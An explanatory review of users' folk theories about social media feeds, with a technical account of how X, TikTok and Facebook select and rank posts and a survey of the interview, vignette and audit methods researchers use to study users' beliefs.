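# Folk theories of social media feeds, and whether teaching people how recommendation works changes them

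## What a folk theory of a feed is

A social media feed is a list of posts that software chooses for a particular user. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and similar services, a ranking system picks candidate posts, scores them for that user and puts them in order. Users see the result but not the scoring, so they form their own explanations of why some posts appear and others don't. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing systems, call these explanations folk theories. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024), a review of 169 publications, found that research on how users understand algorithms has grown strongly since 2018. Some researchers have also tested whether explanation or teaching changes what users believe.

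People who haven't seen a friend's posts on Facebook for several weeks sometimes conclude that the friend has hidden the posts from them. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and showed them the posts that Facebook had left out of their feeds. The title quotes a participant who had never seen a certain friend post anything and had assumed it was because they weren't close. Other participants had supposed that a missing friend never posted or had left Facebook. The friends had been posting all along, and the ranking system had most likely dropped the posts.

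The woman's belief about her friend is a folk theory, an informal belief about how a system works and why. People use folk theories to explain what a system does and to decide how to act towards it. She can use hers to explain the silence and to choose a response, such as no longer commenting on the friend's pictures.

Her mental model is her inner representation of the feed, which she uses to predict how it will respond. In her model, a post goes directly from its author to everyone the author allows to see it. She can reason forwards from an action to its result (if I post a photograph, all my friends will get it) or backwards from a result to its cause (no post from my friend reached me, so she did not share one with me). The terms "mental model" and "folk theory" overlap a good deal, and some authors treat them as near-synonyms. "Folk theory" puts more emphasis on why the feed behaves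 as it does and on the beliefs a group shares.

The woman lacks algorithm awareness, which means knowing that an automated process selects and orders the feed. Of the 40 people Eslami and colleagues interviewed, 25 also lacked it. They still had theories about the feed. They believed that it showed them every post by their friends, and that if they missed one, they had scrolled too fast or visited too seldom. People can also be aware of the process but have hardly any theory of how it works. One participant with some 900 friends had noticed that only about 30 of them ever appeared, and said "there's something going on, I just don't know what it is exactly".

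Algorithm literacy is the widest of the four terms. It covers awareness of algorithms, knowledge of how they work, the ability to judge them and the skill to cope with or influence them. In *What is Algorithm Literacy?*, Dogruel (2021) based a similar definition on older work on media literacy and added the ability to create and design things with algorithms. An acquaintance could make the woman aware of the algorithm in a single sentence, but to become literate she would also have to learn that her engagement (her likes, replies, shares and viewing) affects which friends' posts she sees, judge whether that is a good arrangement, and know what she could do about it.

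### Where the idea comes from

The concept of a folk theory is older than social media feeds. In psychology, Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare (2011) described folk theories as "intuitive causal explanatory theories" that people build to make sense of the world and to intervene in it. Much of the early evidence concerned physics. In the early 1980s, Michael McCloskey found that people hold well-developed everyday ideas about motion, that these ideas resemble a theory popular before Newton, and that they often survive a physics course. Anyone who tries to teach how recommendation works faces the same problem.

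Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, extended research on folk theories from the classroom to the home. He called them "folk" because a social group shares them and picks them up from experience or conversation, whereas specialists get theirs from scientific literature and controlled experiments. He called them "theories" because they use abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Andrea diSessa argued that what McCloskey took for one coherent theory was a collection of small intuitions, each of which comes to mind in a particular kind of situation. Kempton thought his own interviews showed more connection than that, but he conceded that the word "theory" might suggest more consistency than people have. If diSessa is right, someone trying to change such beliefs may correct one intuition and leave the rest unchanged.

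Donald Norman reached a similar idea by watching people use machines. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), he distinguished four things that are easily confused. The target system, *t*, is the device itself. The conceptual model, *C(t)*, is an accurate and complete account of the device that engineers, scientists or teachers devise. The user's mental model is *M(t)*. The researcher's model of that mental model is *C(M(t))*, which can be wrong even if the researcher understands the device perfectly. For a feed, *C(t)* is also a problem because, as Gagrčin and colleagues point out, researchers have no definitive ground truth about proprietary algorithms against which to mark a user's answers.

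Norman found that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to run in their heads. The models don't have to be accurate, but they have to be functional. His calculator users pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, whether or not the machine needed it. Some called this superstition, but it was also sensible, because a rule that worked on every calculator spared them from remembering which ones needed it.

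### The thermostat

Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and found two theories of what a thermostat does.

Under the feedback theory, the thermostat is a switch that responds to temperature. If the dial is set to 68°F, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than that and off when the room reaches it. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but doesn't make it heat faster. Someone who thinks this way can set the dial and leave it alone.

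Under the valve theory, turning the dial up makes heat flow faster, as opening a tap does with water. Heat also leaks out of the house, so the temperature holds steady only when the inflow matches the leak. The thermostat does not maintain this balance automatically, so the householder has to turn the dial well up in a cold house, turn it down once the rooms are warm, and adjust it again when conditions change. The theory's clearest exponent was a well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill. He compared the dial to a car's accelerator.

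Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right and the valve theory as wrong. Yet the valve theory leads to good decisions surprisingly often:

- In colder weather, people who hold it turn the heating up. With a device that regulates itself this should be unnecessary, but in many houses the outlying rooms do get colder, and turning up the dial is the correct response.
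- Coming home to a cold house, they set the dial above the temperature they want. The air warms before the walls, the furniture and the person's own clothes do, so a spell of extra warmth really is more comfortable.
- They expect a lower setting at night to save fuel. It does, although the reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its shell. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, insisted that reheating the house would eat up the saving, and he was mistaken.

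Against this stand a lot of needless fiddling with the dial, and wasted fuel whenever someone forgets to turn it back down.

Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory, based on thin evidence from 12 interviewees of his own, 38 households in Wales and 43 college students in Massachusetts. He also had thermostat records from 26 houses in New Jersey. In one house, somebody changed the setting at least hourly while anyone was awake, which fits the valve theory. But he had not interviewed the occupants, and he admitted that a family quarrelling over the temperature would produce the same pattern.

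The woman with the silent friend could have a similar experience if she decides that the friend feels neglected and starts to like and comment on whatever she finds on the friend's page. Most of the aware participants in the study by Eslami and colleagues had noticed that interacting with a friend often brought more of that friend's posts into their feeds. The posts may well come back for this reason, but she will take their return as proof that the friend has forgiven her, which will make her theory harder to give up. A wrong theory of a feed can end a friendship, which is more serious than the fuel wasted by a wrong theory of a thermostat.

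### Beliefs that go beyond the mechanism

People also have views about who runs a feed, what those people want and whether the result is fair, whereas few people care what a thermostat's manufacturer wants. Two accounts of folk theories from social media research allow for these views about feeds.

DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, studied 102,827 tweets from February 2016, when BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ordered by an algorithm. They started from Gelman and Legare's definition but found it too narrow because it assumes strict causal reasoning. They instead defined folk theories as intuitive, informal theories that people develop to explain the "outcomes, effects, or consequences" of technological systems, and that guide how people react and behave. This definition includes opinions and attitudes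 about the consequences as well as causal models. They coded 10,050 of the tweets by hand and found that 23.1% expressed a folk theory. The broader definition made a large difference, because fewer than a third of those theories mentioned any criterion by which the algorithm might choose posts. The tweet that gave the paper its title counted as a theory, although it describes no mechanism. So did the belief that Twitter would show people what Twitter wanted them to see, which is a claim about the company's purposes.

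Bucher (2016), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, went further still by including norms and feelings. The algorithmic imaginary is her name for how people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they function, and what this thinking makes possible. She searched Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm and questioned 25 of the people who had written them. Like the woman in the opening example, a journalist whom Bucher calls Rachel had lost sight of a friend, in her case one from high school. Rachel blamed the algorithm, tweeted that it wrecked friendship, and was angry that it seemed to be making decisions on her behalf. Another interviewee, a musician, suspected Facebook of promoting only the posts that people had paid for.

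Mental models in Norman's sense are for predicting what a device will do, so most of this falls outside them. Motives can sometimes support predictions, as when a user expects more advertisements because the company wants money. Rachel's anger doesn't help her predict what the feed will do, but it may affect whether she stays on Facebook. Bucher adds that users' beliefs about the algorithm can change how it behaves, which has no parallel in home heating. Her interviewees liked, hid and timed posts according to their beliefs, and a system that learns from such actions changes in response.

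Researchers have never fully reconciled their definitions of a folk theory. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) compares four and finds that all of them treat folk theories as informal knowledge but differ on matters such as causality. One of the four, from the cognitive scientist Frank Keil, excludes beliefs that directly reflect formal instruction in scientific principles. On a strict reading, a belief that came straight from a lesson would not count as a folk theory, so the definition alone would settle the effect of teaching. Comparing what people believe before and after the lesson, whatever the source of their beliefs, is more informative.

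### Four things an intervention might change

Explaining to the woman that software selects her feed could change her awareness, her belief about the mechanism, her attitude and her behaviour.

Her awareness changes if she now knows that a selection takes place. Her belief about the mechanism is what she thinks the selection depends on. That belief could become more accurate or less, as it would if she decided that Facebook hides friends who don't buy anything. Her attitude is how she feels about the feed and the company, including her trust, satisfaction and sense of control. Her behaviour is what she does next, such as visiting the friend's page, changing a setting or carrying on as before.

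Awareness, beliefs about the mechanism, attitudes and behaviour each need different evidence. Researchers can test awareness by asking people whether every post by a friend will appear in their feed. Testing beliefs about the mechanism requires a benchmark to compare them with. Only 15 of the publications that Gagrčin and colleagues reviewed sought one, while 102 recorded users' own reflections. Attitudes have no correct answer, so a fall in trust does not by itself mean that the teaching failed. Researchers can measure behaviour through usage records or people's own reports, but neither reveals the belief behind it.

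Bill's case shows that people don't always act on their theories. He believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, yet he sometimes left the dial at a moderate level because he felt that anything higher was sinful, and so acted just like someone with the feedback theory. During the interview he also worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that the questioning had forced this theory on him, that he had since forgotten it, and that he had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before.

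The pattern was different on Facebook. Eslami and colleagues wrote to their 40 participants two to six months after showing them what their feeds left out, and 30 replied. About 83% reported that they now used Facebook differently, but 24 of the 30 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. These are self-reports with no comparison group, so some of the habits might have changed anyway. Still, they show that people can change their behaviour without their attitude to the feed getting worse. Gagrčin and colleagues place all four outcomes under algorithm literacy, so two studies can both report a gain in literacy when participants in one became aware of the ranking system and participants in the other learned how it works.

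## How feeds select and order posts: platform documents, code and audits

To judge whether a user's belief about a feed is right, we need to know how the feed works, and outsiders have had to work that out piecemeal. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) describes two years of such work. Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy read patents, academic papers, leaked design documents and company blog posts to describe the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter), Reddit and YouTube. X has since published far more. In August 2026 it released the numerical weights it uses to rank posts in its For You feed. Other feeds follow broadly the same steps, though the details differ.

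### Gathering candidates

Ranking systems don't have time to score every post whenever someone opens the app, so they first gather a pool of candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the pool held about 1,700 posts in the code X published in 2025. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 35 reach the user.

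Candidates from accounts the user follows are easy to find. The rest come from strangers and are often found through collaborative filtering, which means recommending to one person what people with similar behaviour have engaged with. If a man watches pottery videos to the end, and many other people who do the same also watch videos about baking bread, the system will try showing him bread videos. It doesn't need data on what pottery and bread have in common, or even on what the videos show.

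An older version of X's code did this by grouping people into clusters. kuber.studio's *X Algorithm System Diagram* cites file names that refer to 20 million users and 145,000 clusters. A post that appealed to some members of a cluster could become a candidate for the others. The August 2026 version represents the user and each post as a list of numbers learned from past behaviour, and retrieves the posts that best match the user. The user's numbers reflect both recent actions and a longer-lasting profile.

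Other people's behaviour therefore affects the man's feed even if he never interacts with them. If the other pottery viewers lose interest in bread, he may see less of it although he has done nothing differently. Other people's behaviour also trains the model that makes predictions about him, so its estimate of whether he will like a friend's holiday photo draws on how a great many people have responded to similar posts.

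### Predicting and scoring

Next, a model predicts what the user would do with each candidate. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post. They include the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, report it, or follow or mute its author. A few are quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

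score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability that the user will take a certain action, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that action. Unwelcome actions have negative weights.

A simplified example feed counts only three actions, with invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 2 for a long watch. It has two candidate posts for the same user, a friend's photo and a stranger's video.

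| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Video: probability | Video: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Long watch | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Score | | | 0.60 | | 1.45 |

The video ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo as the video. Most of the video's score comes from the one-in-two chance of a long watch, which counts the same whether the user enjoys the video or only finds it hard to stop watching.

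X's weights in August 2026 were 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and −234 for a report. X multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a user will take that action, not by the number of times people have already taken it. The widely shared claim that one report cancels 468 likes misreads these weights. If the model gives a user a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, that prediction lowers the post's score by about 0.02 points, while a 20% chance of a like raises it by 0.10. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect. A wave of reports could still hurt a post in other ways, for instance by prompting moderators to act.

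Companies choose the weights according to what they want from the feed. Edelson and her co-authors describe feeds by how much they favour active engagement over passive viewing, narrow over broad appeal, unfamiliar over familiar content and new posts over old ones. Edelson writes that people tend to end intense experiences sooner, so platforms that maximise viewing time, such as YouTube, tend to recommend calmer material.

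### Adjustments, filters and advertisements

The sum isn't the final score. X makes several adjustments to it, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* sets out for the August 2026 code:

- To stop one prolific account from filling the feed, X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 62.5%, the third by 43.75% and the fourth by about 34%, down to a floor of 25%.
- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow, which leaves only their original posts at full value.
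- If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20.
- One post that few people have seen, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can get a lift to around the fifteenth place, which gives the system a chance to learn how people respond to it.
- A variety step penalises candidates that are too similar to each other.

X's discount for strangers and its bonus for mutual followers can move the photo to first place in the invented example without any change in the predictions about the user. The stranger's video keeps 75% of its 1.45 points, or about 1.09. If the user and the friend follow each other, the reply weight for the photo rises fourfold, from 10 to 40, which raises the photo's score to 1.20.

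X filters posts both before and after ranking them. The filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that X's classifiers have flagged as unsafe or as spam. X applies 26 fewer checks to posts from accounts the user follows, on the reasoning that wrongly hiding a stranger's post does less harm than wrongly hiding one the user asked for. A post can therefore be shown to its author's followers but hidden from everyone else.

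X adds advertisements last. It avoids placing them next to posts that advertisers might object to, and will reorder ordinary posts to do so. X also stores scored candidate posts for three minutes, so someone who refreshes the feed within that time may get much the same posts again, even if they have liked or hidden some in between.

A user who sees no posts from a friend can't tell from the feed whether the friend posted nothing or a post was left out. A missing post may never have entered the pool, may have scored too low, may have lost points because the friend had posted three times that morning, or may have failed a filter.

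### What the companies have published

Twitter first released ranking code in March 2023, saying that outsiders could determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, noted that the release lacked key parameters and the trained models. A separate file did list some weights. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, or 150 times as much as a like if the post's author then engaged with the reply.

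Bekavac and Mayer audited a later version, which X published in 2025. It has roughly 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They also checked that the live system could reach each piece of code, because the release still contained leftovers from 2023. They found 13 dead ends, where running code relied on something X hadn't published.

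They also sorted components by how much an outsider can learn about them. In the most open group, both the logic and its numbers are public, as with the formula that converts an account's reputation to a scale from 0 to 100. In the second group, the logic is public, but X can change the numbers outside the published code. The 75% multiplier for strangers' posts was in this group, so an auditor of the 2025 code could see that a discount existed but not how large it was in practice. In the third group, the code only sends a post to an outside service and receives a result. X's language model, Grok, labels posts this way, and its instructions were not public. Components in the fourth group appear in the code only as names. Most of the parts that filter and rank posts were in the last two groups.

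The August 2026 release filled some of these gaps. It made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and added the ranking weights and filtering systems, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that people could run some of the systems themselves. X has kept updating the code since. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick's AI-assisted reading of the early December 2026 release, reports that X now checks whether a post fishes for replies and has a rule that strips such posts of their reply points. The public code omits the final switch that would activate the rule, so Mick couldn't confirm that it was live. Outsiders also can't verify that the published code is the code X runs, a problem Bekavac and Mayer raise about code releases in general. They can't reproduce another person's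 feed without that person's history either.

Meta, YouTube and TikTok have published descriptions of their feeds without the code or the weights, and none of these descriptions would let a reader work out which of two posts will rank higher. Meta released 22 "system cards" for Facebook and Instagram in 2023, which explain in plain language how each feed gathers posts, which signals it uses and what it predicts. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, wrote in 2021 that its recommendations learn from clicks, viewing time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes. TikTok said in 2020 that whether a viewer finishes a longer video counts for more than whether the viewer and the creator are in the same country. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's feed, quotes the company telling people that the best way to shape the feed was to "simply use and enjoy the app".

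Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why, and what options users have for changing them. It doesn't require numerical weights, so a platform can comply with a description much like Meta's. Article 38 requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of a recommender system's design and logic, and lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks. The law doesn't mention source code by name (X published its own voluntarily), but Bekavac and Mayer note that nothing in Article 40 excludes it.

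### What outside audits have measured

When researchers can't read a platform's code, they can run automated accounts, known as sock puppets, that behave in a controlled way, and record what the feed shows them. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues ran these accounts in pairs in January and February 2025. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, held about a day apart. In most tests the control account watched every video in full, up to two minutes, while its partner differed in one respect, such as how long it watched certain videos, which ones it liked, whom it followed or which country it appeared to be in. Even identical accounts see different videos, so the researchers first measured how much their feeds differed by chance.

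In Mosnar and colleagues' audit of TikTok, watching had the strongest effect on the feed, and the effect grew when an account watched a video for longer or more than once. An audit by Boeker and Urman more than three years earlier had found following to be the strongest signal. TikTok may have changed in between, but data that Mosnar and colleagues later obtained from TikTok about their bots suggest another explanation. In some tests, TikTok may not have taken the bots' likes and follows into account at all, and following didn't seem to work on its website even for ordinary users. Using a different measure could also reverse the findings. The audit is therefore good evidence that watching changes the feed, but much weaker evidence that liking and following hardly do.

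*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) measured how strongly the feed responded to a user's interest. In June and July 2024, six bots with an interest in gaming each watched between 1,676 and 3,031 videos. Gaming made up 53% to 66% of what they saw, and food, the interest assigned to another set of bots, made up 2% to 4%. These figures don't show which signal the feed was responding to.

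Studies of real users complement bot audits, because bots behave more simply than people do. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they had chosen, and their For You feed, which X's ranking system assembles. For You was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a participant's stated values than posts that matched them (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). Replies seem to be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the system appeared to learn more from replies than from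 more common actions.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported that explanation after the paper came out. 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that X had since given it "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the boost fourfold rather than fifteenfold. Bier may have been speaking loosely, or X may have changed the number. The claimed fall in ragebait is supported only by his statement.

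Watch time appears to matter much less on X than on TikTok. Under the August weights, 125 seconds of predicted viewing add only as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. A user who moves from one app to the other could wrongly apply a correct belief about the first app to the second.

### How long a description stays true

Companies change their weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already altered the weights published in its 2023 release. On X, according to Mick's record, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. The size of the "not interested" weight was about 86 times that of a like in August, 75 times just before the December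 release and 79 times after it. A lesson that taught the August numbers would have been out of date within weeks.

A feed can also change without anyone editing its ranking weights, because the model keeps learning. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed earlier. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and overall use was still higher weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation is that the videos revealed an interest in celebrities that the system had underestimated, and that it then recommended more celebrity content. A habit of staying up might produce a similar result, but the researchers also found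 that the mix of videos in people's feeds had shifted, which habit alone wouldn't explain.

The predictions are harder to describe than the weights. Engineers used to choose many of the features that a ranking model considered, such as an account's follower count, and could list them. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X said with its January 2026 release that it had eliminated hand-engineered features. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, now learns from users' past actions which posts they are likely to engage with. The model contains no short list of rules, such as "photos beat links", that a teacher could pass on.

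For this reason even X's engineers may be unable to say why a certain post appeared in someone's feed. If they have kept the records, they can look up the predictions and weights and report that the stranger's video came first because the model gave it a 50% chance of a long watch. But they may not be able to explain why the model predicted 50% and not 10%, because the figure comes from a very large number of learned values acting together, few of which correspond to a reason a person would give. They could remove some of the user's past actions and score the video again to see which ones affected the prediction, but this wouldn't show what the model had inferred from those actions.

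## What users say the feed does: interviews and laboratory sessions

Most users have never had to explain why a post appeared in their feed, and some don't know that software put it there. Researchers therefore need a way to elicit beliefs that users may never have put into words. But people also learn something from any question that gets them talking, and it may lead them to make up a theory on the spot, as Bill did in his interview with Kempton.

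### Getting people to state their beliefs

In an open interview, the researcher asks broad questions and lets participants answer in their own words. For *They have my kundli*, Pranav Malhotra (2026) interviewed 30 Indian social media users for about an hour each. Malhotra asked how they generally used social media and how they thought it recommended content, and did not use the word "algorithm" until the last set of questions. An interviewer who uses the word first reveals that an automated process exists. Most participants said "algorithm" before Malhotra did.

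Broad questions rarely suggest an answer, but people still adapt what they say to the person asking. Malhotra warns that participants may have overstated their knowledge to impress the interviewer. They may also have talked so much about Instagram because they assumed that an interviewer of their own class would share their interest in it.

A researcher can also ask about a hypothetical case, such as "If your friend publishes a public post, will it reach you?" Someone who answers "yes, always" believes that nothing selects the posts, and can say so without technical vocabulary. "No" is harder to interpret, because the person may mean that software will leave the post out or that they will be asleep when it arrives. The question also suggests that the post might not arrive, so someone who has never wondered about this may say "no" to avoid sounding naive, and then make up a reason.

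Vignettes are short stories about a character to whom something happens. Felaco (2025), in *Making Sense of Algorithm*, put five of them to 50 TikTok users in Italy, aged 18 to 26:

- Luca, a vet who mostly watches videos about animal care, notices that TikTok is suggesting something different.
- Enrica finds her For You page dull at first, but as she uses the app every day the videos come closer to her interests.
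- Chiara has just joined, sees little that interests her and doesn't know how to reach anything else.
- Antonio discovers that TikTok won't let him search for content about eating disorders.
- Andrea makes LGBTQ+ videos that get fewer views than he hoped for, although they are of high quality and follow TikTok's rules.

None of the stories contains the word "algorithm". Participants said whether they had experienced or heard of anything similar and what the character should do. Felaco reasons that people speak more candidly about a character than about themselves. Everyone also responds to the same material, which makes the answers easier to compare than those from open interviews.

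The drawback is that a story may supply the belief that a participant then expresses. Enrica's feed improves as she uses the app, so a participant who says that TikTok learns from use may only be repeating the story. Answers that contradict the story are more revealing, because participants can't have got them from it. One 18-year-old thought the quality of the videos was probably to blame for Andrea's poor results, although Felaco describes the quality as high.

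In think-aloud studies, people say what they are thinking as they use the feed. Lapides, Chokshi and colleagues (2015), in *News Feed*, interviewed Facebook users this way while they browsed casually. Participants talk about the posts in front of them, so they don't have to rely on memory. But someone who would normally scroll past a post without a thought has to say something about it, and may invent a reason on the spot. Participants also can't comment on posts that the ranking system left out.

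Researchers can get round this by showing people data about their own feeds, as Eslami and colleagues did with a tool they built called FeedVis. According to Social Science Space, a website that reported on a talk about the project, the tool displayed two columns. The left column held every post by the user's friends, the right column held the posts that had reached the feed, and highlighting marked those that appeared in both. Participants were astonished at how long the left column was.

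Of these methods, FeedVis gives respondents the most information. Its two columns show that something selects the posts, which most participants had not known. The researcher then asks them to explain a pattern they first saw that day.

### Ten theories of the Facebook feed

*First I "like" it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) identifies ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw such displays. The Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* gives an example of each in participants' own words.

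- Personal Engagement Theory: the more you interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts you see. One participant would like a post and then hide it, so as to show appreciation without getting constant news on the subject.
- Global Popularity Theory: the more people like or comment on a post, the more people get to see it. One participant applied this to clicks on the like button and to comments alike.
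- Format Theory: the type of post affects how far it travels. One participant had concluded that plain text reached the most people and that Facebook cut the audience as soon as a photo or video was attached.
- Narcissus Theory: you see more from people who resemble you. A participant thought this might explain why people from the same rugby group showed up more.
- OC Theory (for "original content"): new material spreads further than shared material. The example was a photo you upload yourself, compared with one you pass on from another Facebook page.
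- Control Panel Theory: your settings and explicit choices shape the feed. A participant who had once hidden daily horoscopes thought that this was why such posts no longer appeared.
- Theory of Loud and Quiet Friends: how often friends post affects how much you see of each. One participant reasoned that if Facebook passed on everything, somebody could bury other people's messages by pasting "free the penguins" over and over.
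- Eye of Providence Theory: Facebook is all-seeing, and nobody can know how it works. A participant whose feed showed friends' very liberal posts took this as a sign that Facebook had perceived his own politics.
- Fresh Blood Theory: new friends get extra exposure. A participant offered this as a possible reason why a recently added friend appeared so often.
- Randomness Theory: chance decides. One participant guessed that Facebook sent out about 20% of a friend's posts and might pick them at random.

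Most of these theories are compatible. A user can believe that Facebook favours both popular posts and close friends, and a system that adds up many predictions could do both. The Eye of Providence Theory is unusual because no feed could count against it. If Facebook perceives everything in ways nobody can know, a feed full of liberal posts and a feed without any are equally easy to explain.

The Fresh Blood example also shows how much the method can shape participants' theories. The participant was explaining why a friend was in the "mostly shown" column, a category in the researchers' display that Facebook users don't normally see. Before the session, the participant may never have noticed that this friend appeared often. Eslami and colleagues report that people who had seen the display could develop theories quickly, so the list probably mixes beliefs participants already held with beliefs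 they formed in the laboratory.

At the end of the sessions, the researchers asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds. According to Quartz, the participants drew on only two of the ten theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of a way. A woman who had to get a story by her cousin into her feed said that if Facebook told her what to do, she would do it.

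This is likely because readers can act on these two theories. A user who believes in Global Popularity can't make her cousin's post popular by herself, and one who believes in Randomness can only wait. The Format and OC theories are useful to people who write posts, but the task was to change what one reads. To predict behaviour, a researcher therefore has to find out which theories a person would act on, as well as which ones they hold.

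### Explanations for missing posts

Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray (2015) asked Facebook users in a survey whether they thought their News Feed showed them every post their friends created, and analysed the explanations they wrote. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, summarise the six kinds of belief that Rader and Gray found:

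| Rader and Gray's label | What the respondent believes |
|---|---|
| Passive consumption | No algorithm selects the posts |
| Producer privacy | Friends decide who can see their posts, and sometimes exclude people |
| Consumer preferences | The feed won't show what the user prefers unless the user steps in |
| Missed posts | The feed is to blame for particular posts the user didn't see |
| Violating expectations | Something is going on, because of patterns the user has noticed |
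| Speculating about the algorithm | An algorithm filters the posts |

Someone who attributes a missing post to producer privacy may feel hurt by a friend, whereas someone who blames the feed may complain about Facebook. Producer privacy correctly explains some missing posts, since Facebook lets people restrict their audience. The woman who thought she wasn't close to her friend may have had this feature in mind, though it probably played no part in her case.

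Researchers can't ask respondents what they meant by a written answer, as they could in an interview. Someone who writes only that they miss a lot of posts may be blaming the software or their own habit of logging in once a week. The question also directs attention to omissions, so a respondent with firm views on why one post appears above another has no particular reason to mention them.

Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 people about YouTube, where viewers can get recommendations without connecting to anyone or even logging in. The participants were aged 37 to 60, in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany, and were all well educated but without formal training in computing. They all watched videos but didn't make any. They thought their recommendations depended on their own actions, other users, the algorithm and the company that runs it. Almost nothing in this account corresponds to producer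 privacy, an idea that makes sense only if the viewer expects to hear from particular people.

### Feeds full of strangers

On TikTok, too, users mostly watch videos by strangers, so they are less puzzled when a friend's posts don't appear. Interviewees talk more about what TikTok has inferred about them and whose videos it suppresses.

For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States. Participants believed that the algorithm suppressed content related to marginalised identities, including race and ethnicity, body size and appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ identity, and membership of political and social justice groups. The researchers named this belief the Identity Strainer Theory. They use "algorithmic privilege" to describe the advantage of people whose identities position them to benefit from the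 algorithm.

Participants acted on the theory. Some changed their behavior on their own, some joined in collective action, and some changed how they presented themselves. They also tried to make the identity TikTok had inferred for them match how they saw themselves.

Fifteen interviews can't establish whether TikTok suppresses anyone, and creators can't tell from a view count whether a video did badly because of their identity, its topic, competition or chance. But the belief that TikTok suppresses some people has some basis. Felaco cites a 2019 report by Köver and Reuter that TikTok had restricted videos of people with traits it considered unattractive, and of people with autism or Down syndrome.

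Felaco's story about Andrea closely resembles the situation that Karizat and colleagues' participants had in mind, but the Italian participants mostly explained it differently. Many blamed the creator for weak videos, or thought that people go to TikTok for light entertainment and don't respond to serious subjects. One suggested that Andrea add a joke. Only a small minority suspected that an algorithm was hiding the videos, and two participants attributed the characters' difficulties to chance.

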